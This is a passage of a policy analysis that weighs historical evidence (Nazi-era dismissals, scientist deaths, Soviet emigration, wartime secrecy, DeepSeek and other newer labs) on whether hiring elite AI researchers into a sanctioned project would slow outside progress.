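Counting researchers shows how many people a sanctioned project could take from outsiders, but not how well the remaining researchers would work without them. Economists have tracked the scientists who remained after other fields suddenly lost leading people to dismissal, death and war. The wartime atomic bomb programme came closest to gathering a field's elite in secret, but it still left whole countries' scientists outside, so each case covers only part of the argument.

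### The German dismissals of 1933

In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law expelling Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which employed most German professors. Of the 224 mathematicians at German universities, 41 lost their posts in 1933 and 1934 (Waldinger 2010, *Quality Matters*). They included John von Neumann and Richard Courant.

The 41 made up 18% of the professors. Waldinger measured each professor's contribution by counting how often, over the next fifty years, other researchers cited that professor's 1925–1932 articles in leading journals. The 41 accounted for 47% of these citations. They were on average seven years younger than the colleagues who stayed, and four times as productive.

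This gives some idea of how unequal researchers' output can be. The government chose its victims by ancestry and politics, so the best 18% of German mathematicians must have produced at least 47% of the total by the same measure. Under the AI Futures Project's assumptions about research taste, the best 18% of AI researchers supply only about 32%. Citations probably exaggerate inequality, since fame attracts them, and mathematics may be more unequal than AI research. Still, the comparison suggests that 32% may be too low.

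Under the earlier formula, with an exponent of 0.5 for duplicated work, outsiders who lost 47% of their research input would need 5.8 years instead of 4.2 to close a hundredfold gap. If all professors had been equally productive, the loss would have been 18% and the wait 4.6 years. The delay therefore depends a good deal on whether the project can identify the most productive researchers, even if it hires only a few people.

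### Why students suffered and colleagues did not

Göttingen lost ten of its 17 mathematics professors and Berlin lost five of 13, while 15 of the 33 departments lost nobody. In ten departments the average quality of the faculty rose, because those expelled had been less productive than those who stayed. Waldinger compared students who finished in the same year at departments with different losses, after allowing for lasting differences between departments. The comparison is valid only if the departments had been following similar trends before 1933, and he reports several checks suggesting that they had.

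The data cover 690 people who earned doctorates between 1923 and 1938. When a faculty's average quality fell by one standard deviation, its students became 13 percentage points less likely to publish their dissertations in a top journal and 10 points less likely ever to become full professors. These effects are large, since only 24% of all the students published in a top journal and 19% became full professors.

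Losing colleagues did much less harm to established scientists. In *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger (2009) followed physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938 and found no sign that losing colleagues in their own department reduced their output. In the 2012 version, Waldinger reports that even very distinguished scientists made no difference to the output of others in their department.

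In the 2009 working paper, losing a co-author of average quality made physicists about 13% less productive and chemists 16.5% less productive. The drop occurred only among scientists who had written something with the lost co-author in the previous four years. Waldinger could not test for this effect in mathematics because mathematicians of the time collaborated too rarely.

Whole departments lost more, and for longer. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared the dismissals with the damage from wartime bombing.

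| Loss | Effect |
|---|---|
| One standard deviation of faculty quality | Students 13 points less likely to publish in a top journal |
| Colleagues in the same department | No detectable effect on those who stayed |
| An average co-author | Output down about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry |
| 10% of human capital | Output down 0.2 standard deviations, lasting |
| 10% of physical capital | Output down 0.05 standard deviations, temporary |

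These results are compatible because they concern different people. A department that loses its best scientists publishes less even if the remaining members work as before, because it loses the papers the departed scientists would have written. The loss lasts because stars attract other successful scientists, so a department without them recruits less well. Waldinger found that losing stars caused much larger reductions for this reason. An established physicist can keep up by reading journals and writing letters, but a student who needs a supervisor depends more on who works in the department.

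The lack of an effect on colleagues supports the simple count used so far, in which outsiders lose roughly the input of the people who leave. Losses among co-authors would add to this, but only slightly compared with the direct loss. If every remaining outsider also became 15% less productive, the 5.8 years above would rise to 6.2.

The effect on students could be more serious but would take longer to appear. A typical mathematics student in Waldinger's data took over seven years from entering university to finishing a doctorate, including about three on the dissertation. At the measured rates of algorithmic progress, outsiders could close a hundredfold gap before a badly trained generation had finished its studies. Worse training would therefore matter mainly if the project, together with limits on chips, can hold outsiders back for a decade or more. AI research may also depend less on professors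 than mathematics did, because many people learn it from public code and jobs in companies.

### What was peculiar to the German case

German universities took years to replace most of the people they had lost. The government had put dismissed civil servants into early retirement, and universities could appoint a professor's successor only after the professor gave up the pension. Suitable candidates without a post were also scarce. The affected departments had still not recovered by 1938, so the studies measure what happens when replacements arrive slowly. An AI company outside the project could advertise a job the same week a researcher left, though it might have to hire somebody weaker.

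The dismissed scientists kept publishing. Most emigrated almost immediately, and before the war their former colleagues could still read their papers. The German studies therefore measure the effect of losing researchers but not their findings. A sealed project would remove both, and the earlier calculations suggest that the secrecy would cause most of the slowdown.

The effect on individual departments is also a poor guide to the effect on a whole country. Talented mathematicians who no longer wanted to go to Göttingen could go to Hamburg, so one department sometimes gained the people another lost. Waldinger cites quantitative work finding that the dismissals contributed only mildly to the shift of scientific leadership from Germany to the United States.

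A sanctioned project would exert the same attraction, but it would harm outsiders more because it publishes nothing. If famous researchers persuaded good students to join them, outsiders would lose those students and see none of their work. Over several years this could matter more than the original hiring.

The comparison with bombing doesn't imply that people matter four times as much as equipment in AI. Universities eventually rebuilt what the bombs destroyed, whereas a treaty would stop outsiders from buying more chips for as long as it lasted. Much of the physics and chemistry of the period also needed little equipment by present standards, and mathematics needed almost none.

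### Newcomers after a star dies

Sudden deaths are a cleaner test of what a few elite researchers contribute, because they are unrelated to politics and occur in many places at different times. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) studied 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly while still doing research. They compared each star's collaborators with similar scientists whose famous collaborators were still alive. The bereaved collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover.

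The fall was steeper for collaborators who worked on closely related topics and for those whose star was more highly cited. Collaborators of stars with good connections to the main government funding agency did no worse than others, which is evidence against the idea that they had merely lost a patron. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the collaborators had lost an irreplaceable source of ideas. Unlike in Waldinger's data, the effect was not clearly larger for close and recent collaborators, so the difficulty of replacing a teammate can't fully explain the fall.

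Each star had an average of 47 co-authors on American medical faculties, so a loss of 5% to 8% of each co-author's output adds up to the output of between two and four average co-authors, on top of what the star would have produced. A project that hired a star but left the co-authors outside would cause this sort of loss.

Other researchers might make up for the loss. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied what happened to a star scientist's field, rather than to their collaborators, after the star died. They studied 452 life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. For each one, they used an algorithm that matches articles by subject to find everything published on the topics of the star's last five years. They then compared these small fields with the fields of similar stars who had lived.

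After a star scientist's death, collaborators published fewer articles in the field, but non-collaborators published more, by an average of 8.6% in Azoulay and colleagues' working paper. The new articles drew on different earlier research and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. The three economists were surprised that most of the additional work came from people in other fields and that the star's existing competitors did not take over.

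The two studies are compatible, because collaborators can suffer while their field gains. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that stars had used their control of grants or journals to keep newcomers out. Newcomers were apparently reluctant to challenge a leading figure. Most of the entry occurred in fields that had lost an especially accomplished scientist. Entry was weaker where the star's surviving collaborators formed a tight group or could influence who got funded and published.

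This is the best historical evidence that outsiders can replace an elite. If famous researchers now discourage people from trying unfamiliar approaches to AI, hiring those researchers into the project might free outsiders to try them. Some of these approaches might need less compute.

But the 452 scientists who died were only 3.5% of the elite group that Azoulay and colleagues drew them from, and their deaths were spread over nearly three decades. Replacements could come from hundreds of other small fields that still had their leading scientists. A project that hired thousands of AI researchers at once would take the leading researchers from many fields at the same time, including fields that might have supplied replacements. Mathematicians, physicists and software engineers could still move into AI research, though they would need longer to learn the subject.

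The newcomers in these studies could also obtain laboratories and grants. Azoulay and colleagues caution against applying their results to fields with very small teams, such as pure mathematics, or fields where equipment is so expensive that a few huge teams dominate, such as particle physics. Frontier training runs resemble particle physics in this respect, while small-scale work on efficiency is much more like ordinary laboratory biology. Newcomers might therefore replace lost researchers in small-scale work, but not in work that needs a large cluster.

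A surge of highly cited papers also does not show that a field is advancing faster towards any particular goal. Newcomers took biology in new directions, whereas outsiders trying to match the project would have the narrower goal of catching up.

### Soviet mathematicians in America

American mathematics, by contrast, suddenly gained talented immigrants when the Soviet Union collapsed. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians had little contact and specialised in different subjects. Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, used this difference to compare Americans whose subjects overlapped heavily with the immigrants' work to those whose subjects did not.

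The mathematicians in the first group published less, wrote fewer outstanding papers, and were more likely to move to lower-ranked institutions or stop publishing. This is the opposite of what we would expect if good researchers mainly made others more productive. The immigrants' own work roughly made up for the lost American output. Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the total grew much.

A plausible reason is that universities didn't create many more posts and leading journals didn't print many more pages, so the newcomers took some that would have gone to other people. By the same reasoning, a country that loses talented researchers gives some of their positions to people who would otherwise have left the field, so its total output falls by less than the departing researchers used to produce.

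A second study, Borjas and Doran's *Which Peers Matter?* (2015), looked at the mathematicians who stayed in the former Soviet Union. Borjas and Doran found that competition had strong effects among people working on the same topics, so some of those who stayed benefited when rivals left. But losing a very good collaborator did harm. This agrees with Waldinger's findings and with both studies of star scientists who died, in which co-authors suffered more than anyone else.

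For AI researchers outside the project, the scarce resource would be time on chips. If three groups at a university share one cluster and the project hires the best group, the other two each get half of the cluster instead of a third. They may use it less well, but they can run more experiments than before. They gain this time only if the chips stay behind. If the project buys a company along with its data centres, as an American government might prefer, the remaining researchers get no extra computing time.

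AI spending has also been much easier to expand than the total amount of good mathematics. When AI companies gain talented staff, investors often provide more money and computing power, so an influx of researchers might not push others out. Losing talented staff could have the opposite effect, because investors who believe the best people have gone may stop paying for chips. The evidence from mathematics departments doesn't show whether this would happen, because those departments need little equipment and have fairly stable budgets.

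### Scientists cut off from foreign research

None of these cases involved secrecy. The First World War is a closer parallel to secrecy because it interrupted scientific communication but left most senior scientists in their posts. The war stopped journals from reaching enemy countries, and for years afterwards Allied scientists excluded scientists from Germany and its wartime allies from many international meetings and organisations.

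In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) compared scientists whose fields had relied on recent foreign research with those whose fields had relied on research from their own side in the First World War. After 1914, scientists cited recent foreign work less often. Those who had depended on it then published fewer papers in leading journals, produced less research that earned Nobel Prize nominations, and introduced fewer new scientific terms, including fewer that later appeared in patents.

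Losing access to the very best foreign research did much more damage than losing access to a somewhat broader group of good papers. This suggests that a small share of findings can support a large share of later work. If so, a project could slow outsiders considerably by hiding a few major advances, even if it failed to hire many competent people or to hide their routine results. Leaking one advance such as the transformer could then undo much of the effect.

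Productivity fell most, in absolute terms, among the most capable scientists when the foreign work became unavailable. Outsiders who are good enough to build on the project's discoveries would therefore lose the most if it didn't publish them.

Today's outsiders would start from a better position than a German chemist in 1915. They would keep everything already published, including the parameters of open-weight models, and could exchange new results with one another within hours. In 1914 both sides had strong scientific communities, so each lost access to perhaps half of the world's leading work. If China stayed out of the project and kept publishing, AI researchers elsewhere would still have a major source of new methods. If China joined and its laboratories also stopped publishing, outsiders would be more isolated than either side was in 1914.

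Because AI research moves quickly, an interruption sets researchers back further. A chemist who missed two years of foreign journals could often still do useful work with the older methods. If efficiency triples each year, an AI researcher who is two years behind needs nine times as much compute for the same result. This assumes that the isolated researcher makes no progress alone, which is too pessimistic for a large, well-informed group.

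### The atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, is the best-known example of scientists working in seclusion. Many of its leading physicists had fled Hitler's Europe. Hans Bethe, who lost his post at Tübingen in 1933, led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the weapon. Scientists lived there with their families behind a fence, and the army read their letters.

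Hiring did slow one country, Britain, although it was an ally. In 1943 Britain sent many of its nuclear scientists to join the Americans, and its own work on a bomb largely stopped. After Congress restricted nuclear cooperation in 1946, Britain had to start its own programme, which tested a bomb in 1952. The programme relied heavily on people who had been at Los Alamos, so Britain eventually benefited from the several years of experience its experts had gained with the Americans.

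The Soviet Union lost no important physicists to the Manhattan Project. It already had people capable of the work, including Yulii Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich, who had published calculations on nuclear chain reactions before the German invasion. The Soviet programme lacked uranium, industrial facilities and, for much of the war, its government's full attention. David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) emphasises the shortage of uranium after 1945. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test.

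That delay is weak evidence about the value of hiring scientists, because a shortage of materials held the Soviets back more than a shortage of talent did. It is more like evidence for restricting chips. The Soviet case also resembles what the project would face if China stayed out, because in both cases most of a rival's experts are out of reach from the start.

Soviet spies obtained much of the information that seclusion at Los Alamos was supposed to protect. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee who had come there with the British, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed that design. Historians commonly estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one or two years, which is large compared with the four-year American lead.

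The Soviets still had to mine uranium, build reactors and separate plutonium before they could use the bomb design Fuchs gave them. A stolen AI method might need only a few pages of code and the chips that outsiders already have. For most algorithmic advances, one spy could therefore do more damage than Fuchs did. Scale-dependent innovations are the exception because, like the bomb design, they are of little use to anyone without a large facility.

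The American government also gave some information away when it published the Smyth Report, within days of bombing Hiroshima and Nagasaki. This official account of the project left out the weapon's design but described several ways of producing the material for it. Just knowing that a bomb could work was valuable to anyone deciding whether to spend a fortune on one. A sanctioned project would disclose similar information whenever it sold access to a model, because customers could see what the model could do, how fast it ran and what it cost.

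### When journals fall silent

American physicists began keeping results on nuclear fission secret before the Manhattan Project existed. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, campaigned for this, and by 1940 they had a system for withholding sensitive papers. One withheld paper showed that pure graphite absorbed few enough neutrons to be useful in a reactor. German physicists measured less pure graphite, and their programme relied on heavy water, which was very scarce. Historians disagree about how far the missing paper influenced that choice. If it mattered much, withholding that one measurement slowed the German programme more than hiring a dozen physicists could have.

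In early 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, searched foreign journals for reactions to a discovery he had helped to make. He found that the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He took their silence as a sign that they were working on a weapon and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. His letter was not decisive by itself, because Soviet agents had already sent reports on British work, but it supported the same conclusion.

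A sanctioned project that hired thousands of AI researchers could hardly hide its existence. If everybody who had published on a particular kind of memory or training data suddenly joined it, outsiders would also have a good idea of which research to look into. The project could reduce this risk by hiring across the whole field, including people whose work it didn't need.

Outsiders would learn less from leading companies' silence than Flerov learned from physicists' silence, because those companies already withhold much of their best work. Silence from academics would be more informative, since they still publish nearly everything. Restricting publication across all of AI, as some have proposed, would hide the pattern better than hiring selected researchers, but it would hinder more harmless work.

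American patents from the same war are a more systematic test of secrecy. The government put thousands of patent applications under secrecy orders, which forbade the inventors to disclose their work or apply for patents abroad. Officials used the orders most heavily in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials, and lifted nearly all of them when the war ended. *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (Gross, 2019) found that the orders seem to have kept sensitive technology out of public view but also reduced and delayed later inventions that built on it.

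A talent brake depends on the same effect, but the orders also held back American inventors, who might have used the hidden work themselves. A sealed project would risk hiding useful work from its own staff if it divided them into compartments, as Los Alamos's military managers had wanted to do. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, resisted them and held open discussions among the scientists because he thought they needed to know about one another's problems. A project that followed his example would work faster, but each employee would know more that could be leaked.

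Wartime inventors also had reason to wait because they could expect to publish and earn money from their work after the war. So could the scientists at Los Alamos, many of whom returned to universities in 1945 and 1946. Researchers in a sanctioned project might face these restrictions for ten years or more, without a war that most of them believed they had to win.

### Paying scientists to stay

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments worried that impoverished weapons scientists would sell their skills to countries such as Iran or North Korea. The governments mostly paid these scientists to do peaceful research where they already lived, rather than trying to employ them all in one laboratory. Some of the money went through the International Science and Technology Center, which the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up in Moscow.

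The financier George Soros ran a broader programme that gave small emergency grants to tens of thousands of scientists in the former Soviet Union. To qualify, scientists needed enough recent publications in good journals. Ganguli (2017), in *Saving Soviet Science*, compared scientists who just met this requirement with otherwise similar scientists who just missed it. The grants substantially increased publications and made recipients more likely to remain in science, and these effects lasted well after the grants ended.

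Small payments achieved a lot because inflation had destroyed the value of Soviet salaries and many institutes could barely pay their staff. Elite AI researchers are already well paid and have several employers competing for them, so changing their behaviour would cost far more.

The grants also helped scientists keep working and publish more, which is the opposite of what a talent brake requires. A government that gave AI researchers similar grants might keep them away from a dangerous employer, but they would keep publishing discoveries that outsiders could read. To slow algorithmic progress, it would have to pay them not to publish or to work on something else, and neither Ganguli's study nor the Western programmes tested that.

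For *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, Ball and Gerber (2005) asked several hundred Russian physicists, chemists and biologists whether they would consider working in countries that Western governments regarded as threats. A substantial minority said they would. Scientists who had received Western grants were less willing than those who had not, even after adjustment for other differences between the two groups.

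The survey asked people about a hypothetical job and didn't observe how they responded to real offers. Grant recipients may also have already had stronger ties to the West or better prospects, and statistical adjustments can't completely remove such differences. Still, the result is encouraging for a government that wants to keep skilled people from working for a few notorious employers without hiring them all.

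The Russian case is less encouraging for a project that wants to slow everyone else. A Russian weapons scientist generally had to travel to another country and use its facilities to be of much help. An AI researcher who refuses every foreign job can still help outsiders by posting an efficient training method online. Outsiders also include universities and ordinary companies in friendly countries, and most researchers would see nothing wrong with working for them.

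## Case reports of newer laboratories and of bidding for researchers

The Chinese company DeepSeek is the example people most often cite against the idea that AI progress depends on a small elite. In January 2025, when few of its researchers were known outside China, it released R1, a model that did about as well as OpenAI's best available model on mathematics and programming tests. How much this case counts against that idea depends on who those researchers were and how much they relied on other people's work.

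### Who built DeepSeek's models

Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, looked up the careers of the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers and found institutional histories for 201. Of these, 111 had only ever studied or worked at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had been at an American institution, 31 of them for just one year. Only 15 of the 201 had an American affiliation in 2025, so a project that hired every AI researcher in the United States would have missed nearly all of DeepSeek's staff.

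They already had research records, though. The median DeepSeek author had 249 citations, against 338 for the 265 people credited on OpenAI's o1, the model that R1 matched. The averages differ much more, at just over 1,000 and 4,403, because OpenAI's list includes a few extremely famous people. DeepSeek may also have depended on an elite that the rest of the world hadn't noticed. Thirty-one people worked on all five papers, and the R1 paper names 18 of its 194 contributors as core contributors. Four of the 18 had also been the core contributors to an earlier paper.

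When the Hoover Institution published an update in June 2026, the list had grown to 356 authors on seven papers. The share with purely Chinese careers was almost unchanged, at 145 of 271. Only ten of the 31 people in the inner circle had purely Chinese careers, so the core is more international than the staff as a whole. The median author's citations had risen from 249 to 681, partly because other researchers were citing DeepSeek's papers. A recruiter who ranked people by citations would have found many of these authors only after their most important work was public.

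The career data come from OpenAlex, an automatic catalogue of publications, and are rough. They place some DeepSeek authors in current posts at a children's hospital and a drug company, which suggests that the catalogue has mixed up people with the same name. The study also has Wenfeng Liang, DeepSeek's founder, moving repeatedly between China and the United States, while published profiles describe a career spent in China. Such errors would probably make the staff look more international than they are.

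### What DeepSeek invented and what it borrowed

DeepSeek's reputation for efficiency rests on several methods, some of which it invented and some of which it took from published work.

| Method | What it does | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-head latent attention | Stores a compressed record of earlier text, so the model needs less memory when it answers | DeepSeek, 2024 |
| Fine-grained mixture of experts | Divides the network into many small parts and uses only a few for each word | Google researchers published the modern form in 2017; DeepSeek made the parts smaller and changed how they share the work |
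| Multi-token prediction | Trains the model to predict several coming words at once | Meta researchers, 2024 |
| Group relative policy optimisation | Makes reinforcement learning cheaper | DeepSeek, 2024, adapting an OpenAI method from 2017 |

DeepSeek reports that the first two methods helped its second model cost 42.5% less to train than its first large one and use 93% less memory for earlier text. No American company employed the researchers who made these substantial gains. But they started from a transformer, a mixture-of-experts design and a training method that Google and OpenAI had explained publicly.

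Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, took the Muon optimiser from even further away. Keller Jordan, an American researcher, described Muon online in late 2024 and then joined OpenAI. A few months later Moonshot reported that the method also worked in much larger models, and it then used a version of Muon to train Kimi K2, whose design closely follows DeepSeek's V3. OpenAI gained a good researcher by hiring Jordan, but his method was already public. A sanctioned project that recruits people for their published work will often be too late to keep that work from other laboratories.

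DeepSeek's methods may also be less exceptional than their reputation suggests. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek used compute only 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, a much lower ratio than they estimate for OpenAI. But their data leave out reasoning models, DeepSeek's best-known work.

DeepSeek also had many more chips than outsiders would have under a treaty. The widely quoted cost of $6 million covers only V3's final training run, and Zegart and Johnston mention expert estimates of the true compute costs that are closer to half a billion dollars. That run took about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP on 2,048 Nvidia chips. The compute was over three times the limit in the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, and the number of chips was 128 times what they would let anybody keep unmonitored. DeepSeek therefore shows what talented people outside the leading American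 companies can do with a large data centre, but not what they could do with a small, unmonitored set of chips.

### Matching OpenAI's reasoning models

In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI kept most of that reasoning hidden, but disclosed that it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning and that the model did better when it had more time to reason.

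DeepSeek released R1 four months after the o1 preview and about six weeks after the full version of o1. State of AI quotes DeepSeek's paper, in which R1 scored 79.8% on a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 79.2% for o1, and 49.2% on a set of programming tasks, compared with 48.9% for o1. Moonshot published a reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, on the same day as R1 and reported a score of 77.5% on the mathematics competition.

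The method is surprisingly simple. The model writes several answers to a problem whose solution a program can check, and each answer earns a reward, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. OpenAI's older method needed a second large network to judge how well an answer was going. DeepSeek's replacement just compares the $n$ answers with one another and gives answer $i$ the score

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}.$$

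If one answer out of four is right, it scores 1.73 and each of the others scores −0.58. Training then makes the reasoning in the right answer more likely and the reasoning in the others less likely. If all four are right or all four are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem. DeepSeek and Moonshot both reported managing without the more elaborate techniques many researchers had expected o1 to use, such as searching through a tree of possible steps.

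Two teams reached the same result on the same day, which is good evidence that outsiders can replace absent top researchers, at least when they know that a result is possible. Hiring either team would not have delayed others for long. OpenAI's short public description was apparently enough of a hint, so a project that used such a model only internally would be much harder for outsiders to copy.

Matching o1 was still catch-up progress, because OpenAI had announced o1's successor, o3, a month before R1 appeared. R1 and o1 may also have been less alike in use than their test scores suggested. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that no one used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas the newer Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 can do many of the programming and office tasks that made Anthropic's models profitable.

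### Training on other companies' outputs

Distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers, might explain part of this speed. DeepSeek's R1 paper compares it directly with reinforcement learning. The researchers trained one copy of a medium-sized Alibaba model with large-scale reinforcement learning and another on about 800,000 examples prepared mainly with R1. On the same mathematics competition, the first copy scored 47.0% and the second 72.6%. For a group with a small model, access to a stronger one helped more than repeating the research.

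DeepSeek was distilling its own model in that experiment. The dispute is whether Chinese companies also distilled American models without permission. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs that DeepSeek had done this. DeepSeek later said that it hadn't deliberately trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs, though the web pages in its training data contained text generated by other models.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to TechInformed. DeepSeek accounted for only a little over 150,000 of those exchanges, if the breakdown in VPNCentral's *Anthropic Exposes Chinese AI Labs' Claude Distillation Attacks with 16M+ Exchanges* is right.

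Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) makes allegations on a larger scale. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that Anthropic linked more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, through over 3,500 accounts. Anthropic treats the accounts as a single operation because they all used one fixed prompt designed to extract Claude's reasoning. NDTV Profit's *China Probes AI Startups DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Claude Data Routing, Breaches* reports 12.1 million exchanges for DeepSeek in two weeks of July. Anthropic says that DeepSeek and Moonshot secretly passed some of their customers' questions to Claude, and that Moonshot showed its customers Claude's answers as if Kimi had written them.

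American security agencies made similar accusations against six Chinese companies two days before Anthropic's September report. Their advisory says the practice began by late 2024 and significantly shortens development, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and a pretext for monopoly. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a ministry spokesperson describes distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. In July, Beijing had accused American companies of training on Chinese models. Anthropic's own use of other people's material is also open to criticism. Fortune (2026) notes that the company paid $1.5 billion in 2025 to settle a lawsuit by authors who said it had downloaded their books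 from pirate libraries.

Anthropic can count the exchanges but can't see what a competitor did with them, and it gains commercially if customers and governments distrust Chinese models. But the Chinese replies are mostly general defenses of distillation, with little about fraudulent accounts. China's internet regulator is now investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over possible leaks of user data, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. The investigation won't settle how the companies trained their models, but it suggests that Beijing takes the claim about rerouted questions seriously.

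A large number of exchanges also doesn't show how much capability came from them. DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, so exchanges in July can't have helped to build it. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges are nearly 190 times the number of examples in DeepSeek's experiment, which is easily enough to matter. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, argues that Chinese laboratories have excellent researchers and strong models of their own, and that distillation shortens the expensive last stage of getting from a strong model to one near the frontier. This middle view fits the evidence better than either government's account.

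A sealed project could deny outsiders this help without hiring anyone, but only if it stopped selling access to its best models altogether. Anthropic already bans customers in China and had strong reason to enforce the ban, yet it still served those 151 million exchanges in three months. Exame also reports an allegation that Alibaba used Claude for AI research, including work on reinforcement learning and model design. Customers of a sanctioned project could do the same and get some of the help its researchers would otherwise have given them.

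### The four-month lag

Open-weight models, many of them from Chinese companies, have stayed close to the best closed ones. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 they have trailed by an average of four months, or eight points, on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI earlier estimated a gap of three months and seven points, and its publication *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says the lag has widened slightly since October 2025.

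The lag can be short even when the difference in ability is large, if the leading models are improving quickly. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures the lag as the time since any closed model first reached the open model's score. By that measure, the open-weight GLM-5.2 was only 3.4 months behind in June, when it matched GPT-5.4 with a score of 51 on another combined index. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60. Developers can also prepare for well-known tests, and comparisons on private questions suggest a lag almost twice as long.

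These figures measure how quickly open developers catch up while knowledge still reaches them, not how good their own research is. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu, the company behind GLM, combined. If open developers had a tenth of the leaders' training compute and closed the gap in four months through better methods alone, the compute needed for a given level of performance would have to fall a thousandfold each year. Much of Anthropic's compute spending goes on serving customers, so the gap in training compute may be smaller, but even a threefold gap would require a 27-fold fall each year, compared with the threefold to twentyfold range of the estimates collected earlier.

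Open developers must therefore be benefiting from something besides research under a fixed compute budget. They keep buying chips, read one another's papers, hire people who have worked elsewhere and start from models that others have released. Some of them probably also train on closed models' outputs. A sealed project would cut off whatever still comes from the leading companies, while a treaty would stop the growth in chips. Outsiders would therefore face a lag of at least about four months under a sanctioned project.

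It is also a fair estimate of how long a leading company could pause today before open-weight models caught up. MacAskill wants his project to be able to pause for several months at a time, so it would need a longer lead than any company has now, whether it got that lead from chips, secrecy or hiring.

### Companies founded by people who left

Unlike DeepSeek, a second group of new laboratories employed famous researchers. Their cases show what elite researchers can do at a new laboratory and what happens to the employers they leave.

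| Company | Where founders had worked | First release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2021 | OpenAI | Claude, March 2023 |
| Mistral, April 2023 | Meta and Google DeepMind | An open-weight model, September 2023 |
| xAI, 2023 | Google, OpenAI and others | Grok, November 2023 |
| Safe Superintelligence, June 2024 | OpenAI and others | None by the end of 2025 |
| Thinking Machines, February 2025 | Mostly OpenAI | A tool for fine-tuning open-weight models, October 2025 |

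Mistral is the fastest example of a newer laboratory catching up. Two of its three founders had worked on Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. Five months after it was founded, Mistral released a model that beat a Llama 2 model almost twice its size on the tests Mistral reported. Anthropic is the most successful example, and its founders included the first author of the GPT-3 paper and OpenAI's head of research. A few dozen people like these can apparently build a serious competitor within about two years if a sanctioned project fails to hire them and someone gives them chips.

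Famous founders did not guarantee an early model release. Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines both raised billions of dollars on their founders' reputations, but neither had released a large model of its own by the end of 2025. Safe Superintelligence never meant to sell early products, so its lack of a release is weak evidence about its research. xAI had both experienced founders and one of the world's largest computing clusters. Half of its twelve founders had left by February 2026, but the company kept releasing models.

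The former employers are more informative about a talent brake. OpenAI lost Anthropic's founders around the end of 2020 and still released ChatGPT and GPT-4 ahead of its competitors. All eight inventors of the transformer had left Google by 2023, and Google remained one of the leading developers. These cases suggest that a large organisation can replace its best people when it has plenty of money, chips and excellent applicants, as both companies did. Outsiders who lost their best researchers to a sanctioned project would have few chips, and many of the excellent applicants would be in the project too.

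Google also paid heavily to get back one of the eight, Noam Shazeer, who stood out on Cottier and colleagues' list of innovations. He had left to found a chatbot company, Character.AI. In 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license the company's technology and rehire Shazeer and some of his colleagues. The price included buying out investors, so it isn't a salary. Still, Google probably would not have paid so much if its managers believed that a good ordinary engineer could do the same job.

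### The newcomers nobody hears about

All these companies became well known because they succeeded or because their founders were already famous. More than a hundred Chinese organisations had released large language models by the end of 2023, and hardly anyone outside China studies the ones that fell behind. A fair test of whether unknown researchers can replace top ones would need a list of every group that tried, with its staff, chips and results, and no such list exists.

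DeepSeek is a poor guide to what a typical group of outsiders could achieve, because we don't see the groups that failed. Suppose a hundred such groups try to match the project, and each has a 3% chance of success. About three will succeed, and people will study those three and conclude that famous researchers are unnecessary. If hiring top researchers into the project cut each group's chance to 1%, the effect on a typical group would be very large, but the groups that succeeded would look much the same.

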